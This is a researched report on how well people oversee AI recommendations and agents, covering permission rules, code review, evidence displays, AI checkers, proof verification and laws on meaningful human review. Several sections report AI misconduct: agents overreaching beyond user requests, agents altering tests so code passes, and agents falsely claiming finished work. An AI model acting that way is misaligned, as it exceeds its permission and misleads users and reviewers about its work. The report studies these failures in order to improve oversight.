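Rules set in advance could reduce approval fatigue, because one decision can replace many. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

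One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model had allowed eight actions and left ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the user. Before the day began, the third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. All other actions ran automatically.

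| | Approval of every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total intervention time | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval of every action did. The gap between the rules and automated review was smaller and was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most of the necessary actions through.

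People mostly used the rules to postpone the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were prompted about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, users had approved 133 by hand, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The rules also saved little time. Participants spent about 98 seconds answering prompts and 31 seconds writing rules. The total was 13 seconds less than for people who approved every action, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rules could save more time over many days, since people would not have to write them again, but the study covered only one simulated day.

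The difficulty of checking doesn't easily explain these results. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount, the recipient or the data involved. Errors weren't rare either. In the automated-review group, seven of the ten prompts concerned overreach, and people still approved nearly half of those. Limiting the prompts to the ones that mattered did not make people refuse more of them.

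Some participants may have liked the extra help. Almost everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, although nobody had asked for one. But before the simulated day, participants in the rules group had said that the agent should never take certain actions, and when 56 of these later came up as prompts, they approved 24.

Yan recruited some of the rules group later than the others, which weakened the random assignment, but the result was similar among the people assigned at random from the start. Nobody's real money or messages were at stake. The experiment also can't show why people approved more under their own rules. They may have felt that choosing "ask" had already made them safe, and participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

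### Reviewing the code

Code review differs from approving commands. The reviewer reads a diff, which shows the lines the agent has added or removed, and decides whether to accept them into the project. She can take her time, return to the code later and run tests on it. But she has to compare the code with what it is supposed to do, which the diff may not show.

Suppose a shop gives a 10 per cent discount on orders of $100 or more, and an agent writes code that applies it to orders of more than $100. The line is short and easy to read. Tests on orders of $50 and $150 would pass. To find the mistake, the reviewer has to know the exact rule and think of an order of exactly $100.

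Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers sometimes assume code is correct if it passes its tests. But several reports in the file-damage study describe agents that changed the tests to make them pass instead of fixing the code. A reviewer who looks only at the test result would accept both the original fault and the altered test.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55 per cent of developers found it hard to review large changes or changes across several files, and 51 per cent had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible. Sixty-nine per cent agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with the amount of code that agents produce. The developer who gave the agent its task also did not write the code, so she is more like an editor new to the story than the reporter checking a summary of her own article.

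Agents can increase total review work even if each change takes no longer to check. Anthropic says that business customers who adopted automated review produce about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project). A team that used to spend eight hours a week reviewing them would now need ten to review them with the same care.

Direct measurements of review time are scarcer and mostly concern older tools. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which programmers spent about a fifth of their time verifying suggestions from GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly completed code as they typed. In another study they cite, experienced developers using early-2025 tools took 19 per cent longer to finish their tasks but believed the tools had made them faster. Developers' estimates of the time they save therefore need to be checked against measured times.

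Salerno and colleagues cite an analysis of pull requests that people wrote with AI. Projects accepted these faster than purely human ones, with fewer recorded comments and reviews. This could mean that reviewers were less careful, or that the changes were simpler and had fewer faults. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

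The evidence on defects comes mainly from what developers notice. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41 per cent of respondents often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken, and 39 per cent often received plausible but incorrect output. Sixty-five per cent had noticed their code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain. These answers leave out the defects that reviewers missed. To count those, researchers would have to plant known faults in agents' code, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, or trace later failures to code that reviewers had approved.

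## Making a recommendation cheaper to check

A developer reading a large diff, like a caseworker reading four months of payslips, has to find the decisive line before she can judge it. If the system pointed her to that line, checking would take less effort, and she might also catch more errors. Many systems instead explain how they reached their answer. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

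### Explaining the reasoning or showing the evidence

Fok and Weld compared 29 tasks from earlier experiments to find out when a person and an AI system together do better than either alone. In 24 of the tasks, the explanation did not let people verify the answer, typically because it only listed the factors that had influenced the system. The pair did better than either alone in only three of these 24, and in those three it also did so when people saw just the system's answer and confidence. In the remaining five tasks, which include the maze experiments, people could verify the answer from the explanation, and the pair did better than either alone every time.

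The match is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves after they knew the results. Whether an explanation "enables verification" is partly a judgment. A stronger test would have outsiders rate each explanation before anyone ran the experiment.

The same type of explanation can make one answer easy to check and leave another hard to check. Fok and Weld give two examples in which a system highlights text. When asked where Albert Einstein was born, it highlights the words that name Ulm, and a reader who trusts the source can confirm the answer at a glance. When asked whether a film review is positive, it highlights praise for the special effects. But the review ends by calling the film terrible, so the reader has to read all of it to check the answer.

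The difference matters in legal work too. In an invented case, a company sues over an unpaid credit card debt on 3 February 2025. The law allows four years from the last payment, and the system reports that the company sued in time. Its explanation might read, "Account history and date of last payment contributed most to this result. Confidence: 94 per cent." Both factors are sensible, but the explanation gives the reviewer nothing that could expose a mistake. If the system instead showed her the scanned row recording the last payment, next to the filing date and the four-year rule, she could see that the payment was made on 12 March 2020, almost five years before the company sued. The system had misread the year as 2021.

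Evidence may be able to prove an answer right but not wrong. If a path through a maze crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but another path might still lead to the same exit. If the question is which of three exits is closest, Fok and Weld expect people to need the shortest path to each of them. Similarly, a system that recommends the best of several options would have to show evidence about the options it rejected. Some recommendations, such as a prediction that a defendant will commit another crime, can't be checked by the time the reviewer has to decide.

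When people can verify answers easily, even a poor system can help. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, a person classifies 80 per cent of images correctly and the system only 10 per cent. If she can always tell when the system is right, she accepts those answers and does the rest herself, so her expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82 per cent. She gains only two percentage points, and has to look at nine wrong suggestions for every right one.

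### What different displays save

A link to the exact passage saves the reviewer from searching the file. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. Participants judged details that an AI system had extracted from science articles, such as where a study took place. About 30 per cent of the details were wrong. One group checked them against the full article, a second against the three paragraphs that best matched the proposed answer, and a third against an AI-written explanation of the answer.

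The paragraphs and the explanations both made people faster. People with the paragraphs judged about as accurately as those with the full article, but people with the explanations missed more errors. Irons and colleagues suggest that the full article may still be better for complex checks.

Highlighting can persuade people as well as inform them. In *HoT* (2025), an AI model marked the facts that supported its answers to arithmetic and reading questions. People took about 47 seconds to judge an answer with the highlights and 62 seconds without them. With highlights, they recognised 84 per cent of the correct answers, up from 79 per cent, but fewer of the wrong ones. The highlighted numbers in an arithmetic problem can all be copied correctly even when the calculation is wrong, so they may not reveal the error the way a maze path does when it crosses a wall.

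To check a calculated figure, the reviewer needs the steps as well as the source. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot reporting that 31.3 per cent of an online shop's users leave between filling a cart and checking out. When the chatbot's user points at the number, a panel shows that the software selected mobile visitors from South Africa, of whom 67.3 per cent filled a cart and 36 per cent reached the checkout. The 31.3 per cent is therefore a share of all the selected visitors, including those who never filled a cart. Among visitors who filled a cart, 46.5 per cent left before the checkout.

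Law and colleagues tested these panels in two experiments with 90 people each. When every claim was correct, people rated the claims more accurate with the panels than with no explanation. When some claims were wrong, people rated the wrong ones less accurate with the panels than with computer code or no explanation. A designer would want this pattern, but the experiments measured ratings of accuracy, not decisions with consequences.

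*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a fuller "evidence packet" for figures that software reads from scanned documents. It contains the value, the exact printed text, its place on the page, any rule the system used to convert it, and the result of a consistency check. In one example, a bank statement prints a payroll payment as "(480,000.00)", with brackets marking a negative amount. If the system records it as positive, the reviewer can see from the packet that the system read the digits correctly but got the sign wrong. The account balance confirms the sign error, because it falls from 2,610,250 to 2,130,250.

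Lonkar warns that sums can agree by coincidence, so checking the arithmetic shouldn't replace looking at the source. Nobody has yet tested the proposed packet on reviewers, and they could end up skimming a long one.

A timeline saves the reviewer from collecting and sorting dates. In the technician's unemployment case, it would list the 9 a.m. recommendation directly above the 4 p.m. deadline for his reply, so the reviewer would see without opening the log that the recommendation was made before his reply was due. For this to work, the timeline has to include the agency's own actions as well as the events at work. It would still omit an email that nobody had added to the file.

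With a list of conditions, the reviewer doesn't have to find the rule and split it into separate tests. For the technician, the list might show that he left over a pay cut and that the file contains no evidence about whether he objected. The list needs a separate label for missing evidence, or the objection condition will be marked "unmet" just because the file doesn't mention it. If the designers forgot an exception, nothing on the screen would show that it was missing.

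### An experiment with evidence and explanations

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people still open the evidence when they also have an explanation. Each of 208 participants saw eight factual claims with an AI system's verdict on each, and half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research, with two evidence documents one click away in the same window. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the system's certainty as a percentage.

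| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Accepted correct verdicts | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Accepted wrong verdicts | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |

People given explanations opened less of the evidence, but the small differences in how often they accepted verdicts could easily be due to chance. The explanations quoted or summarised the documents, so some people may have found what they needed without opening them. That would have saved them effort, but they would have depended on the system to quote fairly. Warren and colleagues warn that an explanation built on selected quotations could be very persuasive.

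All but three of the 208 people opened some of the evidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helped people evaluate the verdicts, but every group had that access, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without it. People could also choose to do more research without having to carry it out, which made it easier to turn down a verdict than it would be in an office.

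### A tool for reviewing default judgments

When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can rule for the other side by default. In California, defendants respond in fewer than 9 per cent of debt collection cases, so the court is often the only one checking the claim. The Los Angeles Superior Court sends as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year to its staff, who have a few minutes per case to verify roughly a dozen legal requirements. At four minutes each, 30,000 requests take 2,000 hours. In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues had law students review similar files carefully, which took 14 minutes per case. At that rate, the work would take 7,000 hours.

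Worledge and colleagues audited 100 cases in which a California court granted default judgment to debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and try to collect them. In 37 cases, the company should have had to correct its papers before judgment. Four judgments should have been smaller, and four more should have been denied, for example because the time limit had passed or essential evidence was missing. In a separate sample of 100 requests, the court rejected none on the grounds the audit covered, although six had defects serious enough to require denial.

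Their tool, the Default Assistant, reads the case file, which averages about 55 pages. For each test, it retrieves the four or ten most relevant pages, and a language model, GPT-4.1, picks out the relevant quotes and tables. Ordinary software then looks for each quote in the original file and discards any it can't find. The model uses what remains to write a recommendation of "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and a short explanation with links to the highlighted passages. Checking the quotes against the file prevents invented quotations, but the model can still choose the wrong passage or misunderstand the right one.

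In the experiment, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and then each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Some had the Default Assistant, and the others had only the files and a checklist. The table shows how often each group was right about the seven requirements.

| Requirement | Students alone | Tool alone | Students with tool | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and four-year limit | 78% | 86% | 88% | 33% |
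| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 94% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 86% | 89% | 91% | 31% |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 87% | 92% | 92% | 19% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 96% | 98% | 99% | 30% |
| Request consistent with the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 90% | 23% |

On average, students with the tool were 4.9 percentage points more accurate and spent 12.6 fewer seconds on each requirement, or about a quarter less time. The accuracy gains were statistically reliable for the payment date and the balance, which both require searching many pages. For the payment date, students with the tool also did slightly better than the tool alone, so they probably corrected some of its mistakes.

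Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The reported rates imply that, on the payment date, students working alone caught 32 of 35 defects but rejected about 44 valid claims. With the tool, they caught 34 defects and rejected about 24 valid claims. For the debtor's address and the balance, students with the tool caught slightly fewer defects, with a difference of at most two cases for each.

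A tool that mainly corrects excessive strictness might help the court less than it helped the students, who were too strict, because court staff are too lenient and rarely reject anything. Worledge and colleagues expect it to help the court more, because the students were readier to reject and had an explicit checklist and extra time, which left less room for the tool to help them find defects. They plan a year-long study at the court before any permanent use.

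The experiment also can't show how much of the benefit came from the linked evidence. No group saw the recommendations without links, and the results don't include how often students followed them. A student who copied every recommendation would have matched the "tool alone" column and finished even sooner.

### Missing evidence and unopened links

A system that makes a mistake may also choose the evidence the reviewer sees for it. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, software found the three paragraphs by searching for words from the proposed answer, so a wrong answer influenced what the reviewer saw. The Default Assistant can quote only from pages it has retrieved. Nine of the students' cases had a defect in the chain of owners, and the evidence of such a defect may be spread over several documents. Students caught five of the nine with the tool and five without it.

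More citations don't solve the problem of checking a recommendation. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that how often chatbots cited sources did not predict how accurate they were.

Reviewers can find some of these errors if they can see how the system searched. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that shows food scientists the evidence before the answer, along with the search behind it. One of the six scientists who tried it wondered why so few foods appeared for heart disease. The software had searched for pulmonary heart disease, a narrower condition. The same scientist doubted a claim that blueberries contain curcumin, opened the source and found that researchers had injected the curcumin into the berries.

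In both cases the scientist knew enough to be suspicious. Lee and colleagues point out that if the system hasn't retrieved a fact the user doesn't know, nothing on the screen shows that it is missing. Even the tool's preview of the evidence is an AI-written summary, which could leave out or distort what the system found. A reviewer in an unfamiliar field would need other help, such as a list of the documents a complete file should contain.

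People may also ignore the links. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing records from 900 American adults. When a Google search page had an AI summary, they clicked a source in the summary on 1 per cent of visits and an ordinary search result on 8 per cent. They clicked an ordinary result on 15 per cent of visits to pages without a summary. According to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), the difference in clicks on ordinary results remained after accounting for the type of search.

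Most people searching the web have no duty to verify what they read, so a reviewer should do better than 1 per cent. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students used ChatGPT's references most, yet they clicked on them only about 12 per cent of the time and hovered over them about 22 per cent of the time. They were still mostly satisfied with the answers. Warren and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people clicked on sources between 10 and 28 per cent of the time.

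In their own experiment, 64 per cent of people opened both documents for every claim. The tasks differed in many ways, but one likely reason so many people did this is that the documents opened beside the verdict instead of on another website. A designer could also print the decisive passage next to the recommendation, so the reviewer has nothing to open. The reviewer could still skip the passage, and a click log would no longer show whether she had read it.

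### A second AI as the checker

A second AI system can also reduce the reviewer's work by checking the first, though the two may make the same mistakes. Suppose the first system is wrong in 4 of every 100 cases and the second catches 90 per cent of errors of every kind. Then 0.4 errors per hundred cases remain. But if half of the errors come from a misread scan and both systems work from the same faulty text, the second system misses all of those and 10 per cent of the others, leaving 2.2 errors per hundred cases. It would do better if it read the original image.

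An AI checker can also pass doubtful cases to people. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, tested this on 1,918 sentences from AI-generated answers. The AI checker judged 87.7 per cent of them correctly, and the majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, the raters were right on 71.3 per cent and the checker on 60.5 per cent. When the raters decided those and the checker decided the rest, accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent.

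It rose further, to 91.3 per cent, when raters saw the search results and quotations the checker had found but not its verdict. Adding the checker's verdict, reasoning and confidence led raters to rely on it too much. As raters gained practice, the benefit of the evidence disappeared, and the versions that pushed them towards an answer became harmful. An organisation would therefore have to keep testing whether the help still works.

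Showing people possible answers without evidence carries a similar risk. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two candidate answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right. On questions it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and could have been due to chance.

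### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, software can check a proof without any AI judgment. Lean is a language for writing proofs and a program that tests every step against fixed logical rules. Once a proof passes Lean's check, a reader can know that the theorem holds without following the proof, even if the proof runs to thousands of lines. She still has to confirm that the theorem, as written in Lean, is the one she cares about.

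A correct proof can be worthless if the statement is wrong. It is easy to prove that every even prime greater than 2 is divisible by 17, because there are no such numbers. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) reports a subtler case, found while using AI agents to translate a handbook of mathematical functions into Lean. The handbook lists certain numbers in order of their absolute value. The Lean version assumed they were ordered by a different quantity, which contradicted its other assumptions. Any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so Lean accepted the proof.

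Every AI judge that Mei and Douglas tried accepted this translation as faithful, including judges built on models from different companies. A mechanical test exposed the fault by replacing the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one. The proof still worked, so it could not have depended on what the theorem was supposed to show.

Mei and Douglas combined AI judges with this test and with numerical checks, which try out a formula on sample values. They tried the combined method on 471 statements from their own project, some deliberately altered. It accepted 105, of which 5 (4.8 per cent) were wrong. The error rate among accepted statements was 15.7 per cent with GPT-5.5 as the only judge and 31.0 per cent with Opus 4.6 alone. But the combined method also flagged 45 per cent of the correct translations, compared with 18 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 12 per cent for Opus 4.6, and each flag means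 more work for an auditing agent or a human expert.

Some parts of office decisions allow the same division of labour. Once a reviewer has confirmed the date of a debtor's last payment and the rule that applies, software can work out whether a company sued within four years, and she doesn't need to repeat the calculation. But no proof can establish that the date in the software matches the bank record.

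Confirming what a statement means can take longer than proving it. At the time of the paper, the handbook project had complete proofs for 1,142 equations, but only 641 had passed the checks on whether the Lean version matched the original. For at least 501 equations, therefore, the project had proved a Lean statement without yet confirming that it matched the original.

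## Requiring reviewers to check: interface rules, incentives and law

An office that can't shorten a check can still require one. It can hide the recommendation until the reviewer has formed a view, make her write down her reasons, or hold her answerable for mistakes. Lawmakers can count a signature as a human decision only if someone looked at the evidence. The caseworker's check still takes twenty minutes, so these measures help only if she has that time and can recognise an error.

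### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 people who chose ingredient swaps to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. Some made their own choice before they saw the AI system's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These participants overrelied on the AI less than people who saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and those who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others.

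A later trial with medical staff found no such benefit. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI system had been 96 per cent accurate in validation tests, but they had scripted its advice to get worse. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

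Half the participants saw the advice before they heard the recording. The others listened first, classified the recording themselves and rated their confidence, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

Accuracy across both groups fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. In the last block, people who had judged first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the advice first. All the advice in that block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the groups accepted 48 and 35 per cent of the recommendations respectively.

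Accuracy trends over the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but the gap in the last block alone could be due to chance. The reported averages and spreads give a 95 per cent interval for that gap from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The trial is therefore weak evidence that judging first does harm, though it gives no sign that it helps.

Before they saw the advice, people in the judge-first group were about as accurate in the last block as in the first. In the last block, anyone who then changed an answer to match the advice replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

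### Whether the physicians could have checked

The physicians could replay each recording as often as they liked, and they knew the patient's sex and age group and where on the body the recording was made. They had no ultrasound scan, medical notes or colleague to consult. As with the mammogram, they could check the advice only by doing the task themselves. Judging each recording before seeing the advice made them do the task once, but it gave them no further evidence to settle a disagreement with the advice.

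Suppose a physician is right 80 per cent of the time alone and believes that the system is right 96 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree in about 22 of 100 cases. The system will be right in 19 of those and the physician in three, so she does best to defer to it every time. A physician who believed the advertised accuracy therefore had a good reason to abandon a first answer that was correct.

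Schlicker and colleagues offer a similar explanation. In the judge-first group, participants' confidence in their own first answers fell before their trust in the system did, although those answers were no less accurate. The researchers call this finding exploratory.

The physicians had evidence that the system was failing, but they could see it only across many cases. The physician in the example expects to disagree with the system about twice in ten recordings, but will disagree eight times in ten once it is always wrong. In the last block, the picture on the screen didn't belong to the sound the participants were hearing. Yet only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 reported noticing it when the researchers asked about changes.

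Software could count these disagreements and raise an alarm, but only if the first judgments were recorded. A hospital might therefore have good reason to collect those judgments even if they don't improve individual diagnoses. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than a physician under time pressure to detect such a failure, but their trial did not test such an alarm.

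Judging first also takes time. If the caseworker has to calculate the debt herself before she sees the system's figure, she spends the 25 minutes the case would have taken by hand. A quick first impression takes much less time but would expose only the errors she can spot without opening the payslips.

### Delays and written reasons

Making reviewers wait before they can accept a recommendation reduces the time they save by not checking it. If a reviewer must wait 30 seconds and can open the evidence during the wait, a one-minute check adds only 30 seconds, but a twenty-minute check still adds nineteen and a half minutes. Delays are therefore best suited to short checks, such as comparing a name or an amount with a document already on the screen.

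If only rejections need written reasons, an office could remove the imbalance by asking for reasons when the reviewer accepts as well. If r is the extra work of rejecting and a is the extra work of accepting, checking pays when

p × d × (L − r + a) > c

where p, d, L and c mean the same as in the earlier checking rules.

In the earlier immigration example, a one-minute check was not worth the officer's time because each rejection required 40 minutes of paperwork. Requiring him to write reasons for accepting would make the check worthwhile only if writing them took more than 11 minutes per case, or about 18 hours per hundred cases. Cutting the paperwork for a rejection to less than 29 minutes would give him the same incentive without adding work to the other cases.

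A required reason can also force a check directly, if the reviewer can't write it without opening the evidence. She can write "The recommendation is consistent with the file" without reading anything. To write "The last payment was on 12 March 2020, according to the bank record", she has to find the record, unless the system already shows her the date. An office would have to choose what to ask for each type of case and make sure that reviewers didn't let an AI system write the answer.

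### Accountability and targets

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a simulated flight task to study accountability. People who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than people who did not. According to Hondrich and Ruschemeier, this result was associated with more self-critical thinking, which came with more checking.

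The effect of accountability depends on what people have to answer for. Hondrich and Ruschemeier cite work in which accountability could lead people either to verify more or to focus on looking good. In the personnel-selection experiment described earlier, stressing participants' responsibility had no significant effect. A general reminder of responsibility may affect people less than expecting someone to examine a particular decision.

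Hondrich and Ruschemeier also cite a meta-analysis in which people did better on easy tasks when they were accountable for how they worked, and better on hard tasks when they were accountable for the result. This is a problem for offices with complex cases, because a supervisor can see from a log whether a reviewer opened the file, but can't judge the result unless someone finds out the correct answer.

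Accountability changes the checking rule by raising the reviewer's own loss from a wrong approval. In the earlier example, one wrong approval in fifty came back to the caseworker, so a wrong approval took about 19 minutes of her time on average. Suppose the office also audits one approval in ten and returns every error to her. Her average loss per wrong approval rises to about 113 minutes, and at an error rate of 4 per cent she has reason to spend up to 3.6 minutes on a check, compared with 37 seconds before. She would have reason to spend twenty minutes only if about 65 per cent of her wrong approvals came back to her.

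Speed targets work against these requirements. A target of 60 cases in a 420-minute day leaves seven minutes for each, so every full check puts the caseworker almost three cases behind. If she is accountable for both speed and accuracy, she will probably prioritise speed, because her manager can measure it every day. Drawing on 20 years in recruitment, Staney (2026) writes in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that recruiters tracked how fast they worked but never how they worked.

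### Planted errors

An office can measure how well its reviewers check by giving them recommendations that it knows are wrong. Airports have long tested security screeners this way. Software adds an image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that the item was fictitious. The airport learns what share of these threats each screener detects, which it couldn't learn from real bombs because they are so rare.

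The records can also show which working conditions lead to misses. In *When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (2016), Meuter and Lacherez analysed four months of records and found that screeners missed more of the fictitious threats during long shifts with a high flow of bags. Managers who set targets for bags per hour could use such figures to see how much detection they were giving up.

A benefits office could test its reviewers by planting errors, such as a wrong earnings limit or a payslip from the wrong month. It would have to cancel each resulting decision before it reached a claimant, and it would need many planted cases to judge one reviewer. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 errors, her true detection probability could plausibly be from 67 to 89 per cent. At one planted case a day, 50 cases take ten working weeks and, if she checks each one fully, nearly 17 hours of her time.

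The result applies only to errors like the planted ones. It is easy to plant a wrong date but much harder to plant a missing email or an exception that nobody has thought of. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the test cases. If an office plants only simple errors, its staff could learn to find those and score very well while still missing other kinds.

Planted errors are a less promising incentive. Suppose four cases in a hundred contain real errors and the office plants errors in another five. The caseworker has reason to spend twenty minutes checking every case only if the penalty for missing a planted error is worse for her than eight hours of extra work. Planted errors may not make reviewers more attentive either, since inserting extra test cases did not help people find more targets in the breast-screening experiment mentioned earlier.

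### How the law decides whether a person took part

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions cover some contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Because of the word "solely", an organisation can avoid the article by having a person take part in the decision.

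EU data protection regulators tried to rule out rubber-stamping in guidelines they revised in 2018, which require a person's oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice of the EU went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated consumers' credit scores, which banks used to decide on loans. SCHUFA argued that the banks made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

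The ruling gives more weight to the score's effect on the outcome than to the bank employee's signature, so a customer does not have to prove that the employee never opened the file. But it does not specify how much influence is enough, and a bank that checks carefully and usually agrees with the score could look much like one that never checks.

In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the old rule with one on decisions that have no meaningful human involvement. The data protection regulator, the ICO, considers it critical that a person can exercise "real influence" before the decision takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Applying the system's output without considering whether it is appropriate does not count as meaningful involvement. The evidence the ICO saw indicated that employers were using recruitment tools to make decisions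 without meaningful human involvement, although most of the employers it examined believed the tools only supported human decisions.

California has a similar test in regulations that take effect on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes its three parts. The reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, examine it alongside any other relevant information, and be free to decide differently as a result. If all three conditions hold, the system does not count as automated decision-making technology, so the regulations don't apply to it.

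### Colorado's demand for evidence of review

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on the same day and covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care and public benefits. It applies when an automated system's output "materially influences" the decision, meaning it affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor.

The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules in November 2026. As Staney reports from the adopted text, the rules presume that a score, ranking or recommendation influenced the decision if the organisation reviewed it before or while deciding. An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided:

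- what substantial information, other than the output, the person independently reviewed
- whether the person had "the time reasonably necessary" to do so
- whether the person had the authority and the expertise to reach an independent view
- whether the employer has made decisions that went against the output.

The rules give the example of a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores. The manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review, but a manager who simply hires the top-ranked candidate cannot.

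The question about time is the most useful of these for verification complexity because it concerns the organisation's staffing as well as the reviewer's conduct. The reviewer with 120 cases a day has three and a half minutes for each, but a full check takes twenty. Even if she is experienced and independent, her employer could hardly claim to give her the time reasonably necessary.

Evidence of past disagreement is a poorer guide to whether a reviewer checks carefully, because a careful reviewer will rarely disagree with a very accurate system and a careless one may disagree at random. A manager might even reject a few good recommendations just to have disagreements on record to satisfy the rule.

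Logs of opened documents and viewing times would help an employer meet the test, though they can't prove that anyone read the documents.

An employer who rebuts the presumption has also shown that the system did not materially influence the decision. Unless the candidate can show otherwise, the law's duties then no longer apply, including the duties to explain a refusal and to offer the opportunity for a human review. Byte Back (2026), a blog on privacy law, noted the importance of this threshold in August, after the attorney general's office had published two versions of the test for comment. One version would have made it easier for organisations to claim that the law did not cover their systems.

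Staney describes the rules as adopted but not yet final in early December. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and organisations get 60 days to correct a violation. A court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge rules.

Businesses object that they have too little time to prepare. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months or a staged introduction, and complained that the state had published no quantitative estimate of the cost to businesses. Such an estimate would be useful to both sides because it would have to include how long an adequate review takes.

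### Human review after a refusal

In Colorado, a person who is refused something after a covered system influenced the decision can ask for "meaningful human review". The state legislature defines this more closely than many others do. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, consider "relevant, available primary evidence" and not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose and limits, the types of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

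Under this definition, a doctor who signed fifty refusals in ten seconds without opening a patient's records would not have carried out a meaningful review. But the organisation has to offer a review only on request, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". It can therefore refuse a long check more easily than a short one, even though errors may be hard to find in cases that take long to check.

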